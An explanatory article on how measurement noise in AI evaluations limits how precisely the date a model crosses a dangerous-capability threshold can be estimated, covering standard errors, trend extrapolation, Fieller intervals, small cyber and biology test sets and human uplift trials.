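# Evaluation noise and how precisely the date of an AI capability threshold crossing can be known

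## Capability thresholds, tests and crossing dates

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model could contribute to severe harm, so its developer or a government wants stronger safeguards in place. They worry most about abilities in weapons development, computer intrusion and AI research. Developers test for these abilities by scoring a model on collections of questions, programming jobs or simulated attacks. The crossing date is the date on which a model's true score, meaning its score without measurement error, first reaches a stated threshold. Evaluators can't observe this date directly, so they estimate it from measured scores, and errors in those scores cause errors in the estimated date. More effort removes part of this error, but whether it could remove all of it depends on what the threshold refers to.

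### From a threshold to a test score

Capability thresholds are usually first described in words, and the two examples here contain no numbers. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the company's definition of its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. A threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers systems that significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons.

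To measure whether a model has reached a threshold, an evaluator has to choose a test to represent the company's written description and a score that counts as reaching it. For cyberattacks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. The paper describes this test as the best public proxy for the multi-step, autonomous ability in the companies' descriptions, but adds that it does not directly estimate how often real attacks would succeed. Evaluators have to judge how closely the proxy matches the real danger, because more testing on the simulated network cannot settle that question.

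Companies differ in how much they specify in advance. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet be very specific about which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. By contrast, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires companies to define measurable risk tiers in advance, in terms of capabilities, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

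Some thresholds are set on the speed of progress rather than on a level of ability. Anthropic has one for the automation of AI research, and one way to meet it is a "dramatic acceleration" in which a year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline pace. In Anthropic's example, larger computers and better algorithms multiply a model's effective computing power by 9 in a baseline year. At double the rate, they would multiply it by about 81 (9 × 9). Speed can only be measured over a period of months, so the date of such a crossing is somewhat imprecise even without errors in the test.

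### Who wants the date

Developers want to know the crossing date because safeguards have to be ready when the ability arrives. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. It tightened security controls, paused internal work with Astra that did not meet them, and extended automatic monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including during training. On September 1, after further evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the level. The announcements are 25 days apart, and the change OpenAI reported between them was in the evidence. Neither date is obviously the crossing date, since Astra presumably had the ability, or most of it, before the first announcement. But waiting for the firmer conclusion would have delayed the stricter controls by more than three weeks.

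The date of a crossing also matters when several developers try to coordinate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories adopt common limits and commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior has reached a particular milestone. A laboratory that read an ambiguous score in its own favor would gain time on its rivals, so the parties would need to know how ambiguous a score can be.

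The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. An estimated crossing date with a realistic margin of error indicates how much delay a government risks by waiting for better evidence, though it does not resolve the dilemma. Regulators also have an interest in future crossing dates. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, included a section for estimated timelines to higher risk tiers in its template for safety frameworks under the EU code (METR, 2025).

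Sometimes people disagree about whether a threshold has already been crossed. In its filing to go public, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated AI research. Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), thinks that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR and relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but did not take part in that project or see the unredacted version. On Cotra's reading, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. The threshold is set at twice as fast, so even a small error in the estimate could change whether the crossing is in the past or the future. Outsiders cannot easily resolve the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that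 METR found most informative, and METR thought much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

### Past and future crossings

To date a past crossing, an analyst orders released models by release date and finds where their scores pass the threshold. Because releases come at intervals, the analyst must then choose between the release date of the first model above the threshold and the day on which a trend line through all the scores reaches it.

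The record of test results is incomplete. METR does not test every release, and in May 2026 its list still had no result for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Each measurement takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time. Developers also have models before the public does, as OpenAI did with Astra, so a crossing date based on public releases will be too late. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

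To date a future crossing, an analyst must extend the trend past the last available score. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar projection, forecasting that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it, even if those researchers were the best in the world. Errors in the old scores affect the projected date by changing the slope of the trend, and the analyst must also assume that the trend will continue. If a past crossing is in doubt, evaluators can retest the old model with more items, provided it is still available, but they cannot test a model that does not exist yet.

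METR's own trend tracks the time horizon, a measure its researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how evaluators find it. They time human experts on each task, fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to those times, and read off the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

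### Items, runs and the interval around a score

An item is one question, task or challenge in a test, and a run is one attempt by a model at an item. Many tests have only one run per item, but METR's evaluators make six runs at each of more than a hundred items. On a simple test, the score is the share of runs that succeed.

Suppose a model attempts each of 50 items once and solves 30. Its score is 60%. The standard error expresses how far a score like this typically falls from the value it estimates, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for items that a model either solves or fails:

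standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of items. A single right-or-wrong result has variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and taking the square root converts it back to the scale of the score. For 30 out of 50, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or about 0.069 (6.9 percentage points).

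A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, here from about 46% to 74%. If an evaluator repeatedly assembled new 50-item tests from the same class of tasks and computed an interval for each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's success rate on the whole class. Thresholds of 50% and 70% both lie between 46% and 74%, so on this evidence alone the evaluator cannot establish that the model has crossed 50% or rule out that it has crossed 70%.

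Three sources of error stand between such a score and the truth:

- Item-sampling error arises because the test contains these items and not other, equally suitable ones.
- Run-to-run error arises because the same model, given the same item again, may succeed once and fail the next time.
- Setup error is the difference in score that comes from the prompt, the computing environment, the token budget (a cap on how much text the model may process) or the scaffold, meaning the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its steps.

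The formula above covers the first two together and leaves out the third. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, show why by writing a score as the true score plus separate terms for the phrasing of the item, the model's sampling settings and the surrounding context, plus random error. They treat the separate terms as systematic shifts. If an unsuitable scaffold lowers a model's score by five points, a second round of runs with the same scaffold will lower it by the same five points, and the average will look just as precise.

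### Fixed-test and population targets

The interval in the example describes uncertainty about a whole class of tasks, which doesn't matter if the threshold is simply "60% on this test". That threshold is a fixed-test target, meaning a score on one particular set of items, whereas a population target is a success rate on the whole class of tasks that the test stands for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy" in *New Report*, a summary of its February 2026 guidance on statistics for AI evaluation.

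Hypothetical model A solves 30 of a test's 50 items every time and fails the other 20 every time, while hypothetical model B has a 60% chance of solving each item. If B also scores 30 on a single pass, the formula gives both models a standard error of 6.9 percentage points. An evaluator then runs every item 100 times.

Model A scores exactly 60% again. Its score has no error against a fixed-test target, just as it had none after the first pass. Against a population target, the standard error is still 6.9 points, because a different draw of 50 items might have contained 26 that A can solve, or 35, and rerunning the old items doesn't reduce that uncertainty. All of Model B's error came from luck in the runs, so a hundred times as many runs cut it tenfold, to about 0.7 points, for either target.

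Real models fall somewhere between A and B. For a population target, Miller's analysis splits the variance of the score into two parts:

variance of the score = (V + R/K)/n

V measures how much the model's long-run success rate varies between items, R is the average variance between runs on the same item, and K is the number of runs per item. More runs shrink R/K towards zero, but only a larger n reduces V's contribution. Miller works through a case in which success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V is 1/12 and R is 1/6. Repetition can then remove at most two thirds of the variance. On a 50-item test of this kind, the standard error is 7.1 points with one run per item and never falls below 4.1, however many runs are added. When the target is performance on a fixed test, V drops out of the formula, and enough runs bring the standard error arbitrarily close to zero.

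The same data can therefore support different verdicts. NIST's statisticians compared 22 language models on three well-known tests and noted that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the fixed test) but not in generalized accuracy (accuracy on tasks of that kind). They also noted that the usual formula gives too wide an interval when the target is the fixed test. An evaluator may thus know for certain that a model has crossed a 55% threshold on a particular set of 50 items without knowing whether it has crossed 55% on similar tasks.

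A threshold can refer to performance on a broad population of tasks or on a fixed test. The wording of the thresholds suggests a population. OpenAI's refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and no test contains those systems. The case for a fixed test is mostly administrative. Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum standard with a shared measurement procedure that outsiders can audit, and two auditors would get nearly the same score on a named test with a named setup and enough runs. But the resulting date is only the date on which a model passed that test. A developer could bring it forward by training on similar items, or push it back by avoiding them, without much change in what the model can do elsewhere.

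The population target also has a weakness, because nobody can list the population, which Miller calls hypothetical, infinite and unseen. People who build a test of hacking ability use the intrusions they can think of, build and grade, rather than a random sample of all possible ones. Jo and Wilson make a related point about wording, since each question typically gets a single phrasing, written by hand. If the chosen items are easier than the class as a whole, the score will be too high and the crossing date too early, and the interval will not reflect this bias. The formula's item-sampling error therefore rests on the generous assumption that the items were chosen at random. This is a reason to distrust a narrow interval, but a weaker reason to go back to the fixed test, because an evaluator who does so can no longer infer anything from the score about systems outside the test.

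## How an error in a score becomes an error in a date

An analyst dates a crossing by finding when the trend line on a chart of scores against time reaches the threshold. An error in the scores moves the line up or down, which changes that date. An error that shifts the date by a few days when the line is steep can shift it by months when the line is shallow.

### Error divided by pace

Suppose the best score on a test rises by 6 percentage points a month, and measurement error makes the scores 3 points too high. The trend then appears to reach the threshold half a month before it really does. In general:

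standard error of the date = standard error of the score / pace

The pace is the rate at which true scores rise around the threshold. The rule assumes that the analyst knows this rate and that it stays roughly constant across the width of the error.

An invented test illustrates the rule with numbers. Its frontier score, the highest true score of any model available at the time, climbs from 20% to 80% in twelve months along a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises fastest at 50% and flattens towards 0% and 100%. Logistic curves are a common choice for such data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), for example, fits them, along with straight lines and lopsided S-curves, to the highest scores to date on 14 AI benchmarks. The invented test's items are drawn at random from the class of tasks that the threshold refers to, each model attempts each item once, and the setup never changes.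 New models arrive so often that the frontier score rises smoothly.

A logistic curve becomes a straight line when the analyst converts each score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The frontier score is 20% at month 0, 50% at month 6 and 80% at month 12. These scores have log-odds of −1.386, 0 and 1.386, so the log-odds rise by 2.773 in twelve months, or r = 0.231 a month. At that rate, the score reaches 95% shortly before month 19.

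In ordinary percentages, the pace at any point on the curve is r·p(1 − p). At 50% this is 0.231 × 0.25, or 5.8 points a month. Dividing the standard error of the score, √(p(1 − p)/n), by this pace gives the error in the date:

standard error of the date = √(p(1 − p)/n) / (r·p(1 − p)) = 1/(r√(n·p(1 − p)))

With 50 items and a threshold of 50%, the standard error is 7.1 points for the score and 1.2 months for the date. Suppose a model solves exactly 25 of the 50 items. The best estimate of the crossing date is the day of the test, but the 95% interval runs from 2.4 months earlier to 2.4 months later. The date spread, the full width of that interval, is 4.8 months.

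| Items | Error in score at 50% (points) | Error in date (months) | Date spread (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so a test needs four times as many items to halve it. Increasing the test from 50 items to 200 reduces the spread in the date by 2.4 months, and adding another 800 reduces it by only 1.3 months more.

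### Thresholds near the ends of the scale

The position of the threshold matters as well. With the number of items held at 50, the errors are:

| Threshold | Error in score (points) | Pace (points a month) | Error in date (months) | Date spread (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.1 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 5.7 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 95% | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 11.0 |

The date is least precise at 95%, even though the score is most precise there, because the pace falls faster than the score's error. The pace is proportional to p(1 − p), while the score's error is proportional only to the square root of p(1 − p). The curve is symmetric, so thresholds of 20% and 5% have the same date errors as 80% and 95%.

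Near the top of the scale, almost all the evidence about further progress comes from the few items that models still fail. A model at 95% fails two or three items out of 50. Solving 48 items rather than 47 moves the estimated date by 1.8 months, whereas solving 26 rather than 25 moves it by about ten days. An evaluator would need roughly 263 items to date a 95% threshold as precisely as they could date a 50% threshold with 50 items.

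The 2.8 months for a 95% threshold is also less trustworthy than the other figures. The usual interval around a score of 95% on 50 items extends to 101%, which is impossible. A model whose true success rate is 95% also has about a one in thirteen chance of solving all 50 items. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so the analyst can't compute a date from it.

For related reasons, METR reports time horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%, but not 99%. Measuring the 99% time horizon accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

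### Faster progress and time horizons

If the frontier score climbed from 20% to 80% in six months instead of twelve, r would double and every date error above would halve. If the climb took three months, the error for 50 items and a 50% threshold would be about nine days, which is less time than METR usually needs for one evaluation. The evaluator would be just as uncertain about how capable a model is, but that uncertainty would span fewer days, and developers would also have fewer days to prepare safeguards.

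Time horizons follow the same rule on a different scale. When the horizon doubles at regular intervals, its base-2 logarithm rises by 1 in each doubling time, so:

standard error of the date = doubling time × standard error of log2(horizon)

If a horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the date is wrong by one doubling time. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) estimates that task selection alone often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in both directions.

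METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) uses this reasoning to defend its forecasts. The doubling time was then about seven months, and METR pointed out that a tenfold error in the horizons would change arrival dates by only around two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at that pace. After enlarging its task suite, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, with a 95% interval from 107 to 161 days. A tenfold error shifts the date by about 14 months at 131 days, and by less than 10 months at the 89 days that METR found for models since 2024.

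Dates in forecasts that extend years ahead are therefore robust to very large measurement errors. This is less reassuring for a developer that must decide this quarter whether to tighten its security.

### Flat stretches, saturated tests and jumps

Because the score error is divided by the pace, even a small score error becomes a large date error when the pace is close to zero. This can happen on a test with one group of easy items and another of hard ones. After models have solved the easy items, the score hardly moves until they begin to solve the hard ones, even if they improve steadily in between. METR cites such uneven difficulty as a reason the percentage of correct answers can be a poor measure of progress over a wide range. If the pace at a 50% threshold fell from 5.8 points a month to 1 point, a 7.1-point error in the score would become an error of about seven months in the date.

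*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, using a flexible curve to describe how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new horizon estimates differ substantially from METR's, and some lie outside METR's 95% intervals.

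In this range, a small error in a model's success rate becomes a large error in its horizon. The error in the date may not be large, though, because models that improve steadily also pass through the range quickly. An analyst who multiplies the horizon error by the average doubling time will overstate the date spread, because the faster pace within the range roughly cancels the larger horizon error. The flat stretch does make the thresholds less meaningful, since models would cross the 3-minute and 30-minute thresholds at almost the same level of ability.

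Saturation is harder to work around. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* counts a benchmark as saturated when the models of a given period all score about the same, which happens as they approach its ceiling. The ceiling can be below 100% if some items are broken. Suppose 5 of the 50 items in the invented test are impossible to solve. The measured score then levels off at 90% and never reaches a threshold of 95%. It reaches 80% at month 15 instead of month 12, and the standard error of that date is 2.1 months instead of 1.5. The three-month delay is the more serious problem because the usual interval would not reveal it.

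METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, so the horizon estimates for the strongest models depend heavily on the assumed shape of the fitted curve. When METR fitted several reasonable curves to the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5, or 0.6 of a doubling, not counting error from the choice of tasks.

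The rule also assumes that scores rise smoothly, but they rise in steps as new models are released. Suppose one model solves 17 of 50 items and the next, released four months later, solves 35. Scores almost certainly crossed 50% on the day of the second release. The rule gives an error of 1.2 months, which is much too large, because no plausible error in either score would change which release was the first above the threshold.

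Now suppose the second model solves 27 items, and a third, four months later, solves 40. The second model's true score is probably above 50%, but with no other information there is roughly a 30% chance that it isn't. The crossing therefore came with either the second model or the third. A central estimate with an interval of several months around it describes this badly, because the crossing can't have happened on any date between the two.

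The success rate on a single item can also jump from one model release to the next. Claude Opus 4.5 failed every run of a public task in METR's suite that involved training a small chat model, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run. If only a few items test the ability, one such jump can move the score across a threshold.

### When the pace is uncertain

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows the pace. In practice they must estimate it from the same noisy scores by fitting a line to several models' results. The estimated crossing date is where that line meets the threshold. Statisticians call this inverse prediction, because the line is fitted to predict scores from dates and the analyst uses it to estimate a date from a score.

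Engineers have the same problem when they calibrate instruments. Parker, Vining and colleagues describe sensors on NASA research aircraft in *The Prediction Properties of Inverse and Reverse Regression*. In the laboratory, engineers set a control surface to known angles, record the sensor's signal at each one and fit a line. In flight, they see only the signal and use the line to estimate the angle. For a crossing date, the release date corresponds to the angle and the score to the signal.

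If the fitted line has intercept a and slope b, and the threshold has log-odds L, the estimated crossing date is (L − a)/b. A standard approximation, the delta method, treats this ratio as if it were a straight-line function of a and b. It gives:

variance of the date ≈ (σ²/b²) × (1/k + (T − m)²/S)

Here σ is the standard error of one model's log-odds, k is the number of models, T is the estimated crossing date, m is the average release date and S is the sum of the squared differences between the release dates and m. Parker and colleagues add 1 inside the brackets because a signal in flight is a new noisy reading, whereas a threshold is an exact number. The 1/k term comes from error in the line's height. The other term comes from error in its slope and grows as T moves away from m, so it is especially important for projections.

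This approximation always produces a finite interval that is symmetric around the estimate, but the true uncertainty may be neither finite nor symmetric. Dating a crossing involves dividing by the pace, and *Ratios* (Franz, 2007) explains that a ratio behaves strangely when its denominator is noisy and may be close to zero. If the denominator follows a normal distribution, the ratio has no mean or variance.

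Fieller's 1940 method avoids the division. For each possible date, the analyst calculates the gap between the fitted line and the threshold. The 95% interval consists of the dates on which this gap is less than 1.96 times its own standard error.

The invented test shows how much the choice of method matters. The threshold is now 60%, which the frontier score reaches at month 7.8. Three analysts each have a different record of past models. Each model is tested on a fresh set of 50 items, and its score happens to fall on the true curve. All three analysts therefore estimate the pace and the crossing date correctly, and differ only in how uncertain they should be.

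| Months in which the models came out | Error in pace, as a share of the pace | 95% interval, delta method | 95% interval, Fieller's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 | 16% | month 6.4 to 9.1 | month 6.6 to 9.3 |
| 4, 6, 8 | 44% | month 5.7 to 9.8 | month 6.3 to 20.2 |
| 5, 6, 7 | 87% | month 4.5 to 11.1 | every date except month 3.9 to 6.3 |

With a full year of models, the two methods nearly agree. With three models over four months, Fieller's interval begins 1.4 months before the estimate and ends more than twelve months after it. The data are compatible with scores rising by anywhere from 0.03 to 0.43 log-odds a month. The fastest pace makes the crossing only slightly earlier, because the scores are already close to the threshold, but at the slowest pace scores barely rise and the crossing could be a long way off.

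With three models over two months, the analyst can't rule out that scores are flat or falling, so the interval has no latest date. It also includes very early dates, because a falling line would have been above the threshold in the past. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) calls this case "exclusive unbounded", because the method excludes only a limited stretch of values. An analyst who assumes that frontier scores never fall can discard the very early dates, but still has no latest date. For a threshold of 50%, the same three models would produce a completely unbounded interval, which excludes no dates.

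Franz recommends the delta method only when the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of its value. METR's trend since 2023 easily meets this condition, because the interval from 107 to 161 days implies a standard error of about 11% of the doubling time. The choice of trend is a larger source of uncertainty, since the doubling time for models since 2024 is a third shorter. Fieller's method does not account for this, because it assumes that one straight line describes all the data.

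Parker and colleagues regard infinite variances as no practical concern in calibration, because a good instrument's slope may be a hundred standard errors from zero. In their simulations, the delta method's 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time when the instrument's error was 1% or 10% of half the range of its readings. When the error was 50%, the intervals still contained the true value about as often, but in a typical design their average width was two to three times the whole calibrated range. On the same scale, the error is roughly 23% for the five-model record above and 63% for the record from months 4 to 8. AI tests with 50 items are poor instruments by engineering standards, so infinite variances can be dismissed as a practical concern only when the record of models is long or the tests are large.

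Fitting the line the other way, to predict dates from scores, avoids the division. Parker and colleagues call this reverse regression and find that it pulls estimates towards the average date in the data. By their approximation, the analyst with models from months 4, 6 and 8 would place the 60% crossing about half a month too early. Repeating the measurements does not remove this bias.

Franz cites Gleser and Hwang's theorem that any method that always gives a finite interval for a ratio can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. In one set of published measurements that Franz reanalyzed, Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while every other method gave a limit below 10. Similarly, if analysts publish a crossing date only when its interval is finite, the published 95% intervals may contain the true date much less than 95% of the time.

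The examples assumed fresh items for each model, but evaluators normally reuse the same items, which makes the estimate of the pace more precise. When the same items are easy or hard for two models, much of the item-sampling error cancels in the difference between their scores. Miller shows that the variance of that difference falls by twice the covariance of their success rates, divided by the number of items. Reusing items doesn't make the estimate of the line's height more precise, because items that are too hard or too easy shift every model's score in the same direction.

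## The size of hazard test sets

The invented test has 50 items, more than many real tests of dangerous capabilities have. Most of the counts below come from system cards, which are developers' reports on a new model's abilities and risks, and from similar documents published in 2025 and 2026.

### How many items current tests contain

In September 2026, Anthropic reported three automated tests of whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could help someone make a known biological weapon. The largest is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of multiple-choice questions with images, which had 322 questions when its developers published it in 2025. The second covers ten pathogens, and the model has to design DNA fragments that would get past the checks of companies that sell synthetic DNA. The third consists of two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen.

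Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on a long task as notable. On the first of the two, Anthropic reported 0.79 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.81 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77 in June, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 in September, so the crossing could be dated to April or September. Anthropic (2026) attributed the June score to shorter answers that skipped small steps the grading scheme credits, and did not think the model had become less capable. That favors April, but two tasks are far too few to settle it. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other. If these tasks are a sample of all tasks of this kind, the standard 95% interval for the average score runs from 0.46 to 1.22, using Student's t distribution to allow for the small sample.

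Cybersecurity tests vary more in size. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers 50 hacking challenges, 12 of which are hard. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12, which took it past the company's alert threshold, an early warning that a model may be approaching a dangerous level. It solved none of 13 new challenges that simulate complete attacks, and the company concluded that it was still below the dangerous level. The published evidence for placing the model between the alert threshold and the dangerous level therefore comes largely from 25 challenges.

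Anthropic's tests include one with 50 categories of crash in the Firefox browser, which the model tries to turn into working attacks. They also include ExploitGym, a public benchmark of 869 known software flaws. Test items are harder to count in simulated networks, often called cyber ranges. The one that Anterola and colleagues use has 32 steps, but it is a single network, and an attacker who gets stuck at step 10 never attempts step 11.

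For AI research, Google DeepMind used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a machine-learning benchmark whose tasks each take people several hours. It left out the other two because they need internet access. The company ran each task 24 times and computed 95% intervals by resampling those runs. These intervals reflect variation between runs but not the uncertainty from testing on only these five tasks. METR's suite, with more than a hundred tasks, is unusually large for this field.

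For the running example, the next table shows the errors if an evaluator used a set of each size to date a crossing of 50%, with one run per item and unrelated items. It leaves out RE-Bench and the long virology tasks because they give partial credit, so the formula for solved and failed items does not apply.

| Test | Items | Error in score at 50% (points) | Date spread (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
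| DNA screening test | 10 | 15.8 | 10.7 |
| Google DeepMind's hard hacking challenges | 12 | 14.4 | 9.8 |
| Google DeepMind's complete attacks | 13 | 13.9 | 9.4 |
| Firefox crash categories | 50 | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| VCT | 322 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| ExploitGym | 869 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

A large test helps date a crossing only if models score near its threshold. Anthropic's threshold on the VCT is 22.1%, the average score of human experts. Opus 4.6 had already scored 48%, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. The VCT is therefore little help in dating any crossing that is still in doubt, and evaluators have to rely on the smaller and harder sets.

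### Intervals for small samples

The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation is fine for benchmarks with thousands of items but usually makes the intervals much too narrow for small, specialized ones. They advise against using it for fewer than a few hundred items and recommend other frequentist and Bayesian methods. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, interprets their results more mildly, noting that with 100 questions the errors are significant only in the tails.

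If the test items are unrelated, the number that a model solves follows a binomial distribution. To check a 95% interval at any true success rate, one can compute the interval around every possible score and add up the probabilities of the scores whose intervals contain the true rate. The total should be about 95%.

| Items | True success rate | Usual interval contains it | Wilson interval contains it |
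|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 96% | 96% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 92% |
| 50 | 50% | 94% | 94% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 96% |
| 100 | 50% | 94% | 94% |
| 100 | 5% | 88% | 97% |

The usual interval works well in the middle of the scale, even with 20 items, but it can fail badly near the ends. A model with a true rate of 5% has a 36% chance of solving none of 20 items. The formula √(p(1 − p)/n) then gives a standard error of zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0% even though the model sometimes succeeds. The same problem occurs when a model solves every item. Adding items helps, but not steadily. At a true rate of 5%, the usual interval does worse with 100 items than with 50, because the number of solved items is always whole and the cutoffs for covering the true rate happen to fall in worse places.

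Wilson's method avoids the collapse by computing the standard error from each candidate for the true rate instead of from the observed score. The interval consists of all the rates p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. This is the same logic as Fieller's method for dates, which also tests each candidate value in turn. Solving for the two ends gives:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

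Here p̂ is the observed score and z is 1.96. A Bayesian analyst instead starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each success rate was before the test. If all rates were equally plausible, the updated distribution after s successes in n items is a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and n − s + 1, and its middle 95% is the interval.

| Result | Usual 95% interval | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
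|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 12 | 22% to 78% | 25% to 75% | 25% to 75% |
| 11 of 12 | 76% to 107% | 65% to 99% | 64% to 98% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% | 0.1% to 16% |

The first two rows are real results from Google DeepMind's 12 hard challenges, of which Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. The intervals overlap, but reusing the same challenges makes the comparison between the models more precise than the overlap suggests. On the invented test's curve, a score of 11 out of 12 falls 10.4 months after the curve crosses 50%. Wilson's interval runs from 2.6 to 18.2 months after that crossing. The usual interval starts at 5.0 months and has no end, because its upper limit is a score of 107%, which the curve never reaches.

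Small samples are a particular problem for hazard tests because scores are often extreme. Scores on new sets tend to start near zero, as with the 13 complete attacks, and evaluators replace old sets when scores get close to 100%.

### No successes in 20 items

Suppose a model fails all 20 items of a new test. If its true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^20. That probability is 5% at p = 13.9%, so 13.9% is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate. The Bayesian equivalent with a uniform prior is 13.3%. The model may well be unable to do such tasks, but this result can't rule out that it would solve one in eight.

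By the same reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro's 0 out of 13 is consistent with a rate as high as about 21%. Google DeepMind made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, so the rate is the share of such attacks that the model could complete at least once. The repeated attempts give strong evidence about these 13 challenges but do not increase the number of challenges.

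How much this matters for the date depends on the threshold. If the threshold is 50%, a score of 0 out of 20 is quite informative, because on the invented test's curve even a model at 13.9% is 7.9 months away from crossing it. But an attacker who can easily try again may not need a 50% success rate. A model at 13.9% would have crossed a 5% threshold 4.9 months ago and a 1% threshold a year ago. To rule out a 5% success rate with the same confidence, an evaluator would need the model to fail all 59 items on a 59-item test, and to rule out 1%, all 299 items on a 299-item test.

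Thresholds that require a perfect score have the opposite problem and tend to date a crossing late. On the DNA screening test, Anthropic's lower level of concern requires success with all ten pathogens. A model that could succeed with 90% of such pathogens would succeed with all ten only 35% of the time. Mythos 5.1 succeeded with one, so this problem has not yet come up.

### Trials with people

In a human uplift trial, some participants use a model to work on a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, while others use only the internet. The uplift is the difference between the groups' performance. These trials match the wording of many thresholds more closely than automated tests do, but they are small. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists a bioweapons trial for only one, Anthropic. That trial had groups of 8 to 10 people, who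 spent up to two days drafting a plan.

Anthropic's trials in 2026 were about the same size. In one, biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten had Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible errors, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 errors per protocol as notable. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3.

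That is far enough from 1.8 to leave little doubt. If individual results had a standard deviation of 2 errors, an average over twelve people would have a standard error of about 0.6. The same data are much less useful for establishing a trend. The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6 errors, but ten people in an earlier trial had averaged 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. With a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of that difference would be 0.9, so chance alone could explain why the newer model did worse. The groups also had different numbers of days to use their 16 hours. These averages therefore don't give a reliable slope for estimating when the average will reach 1.8.

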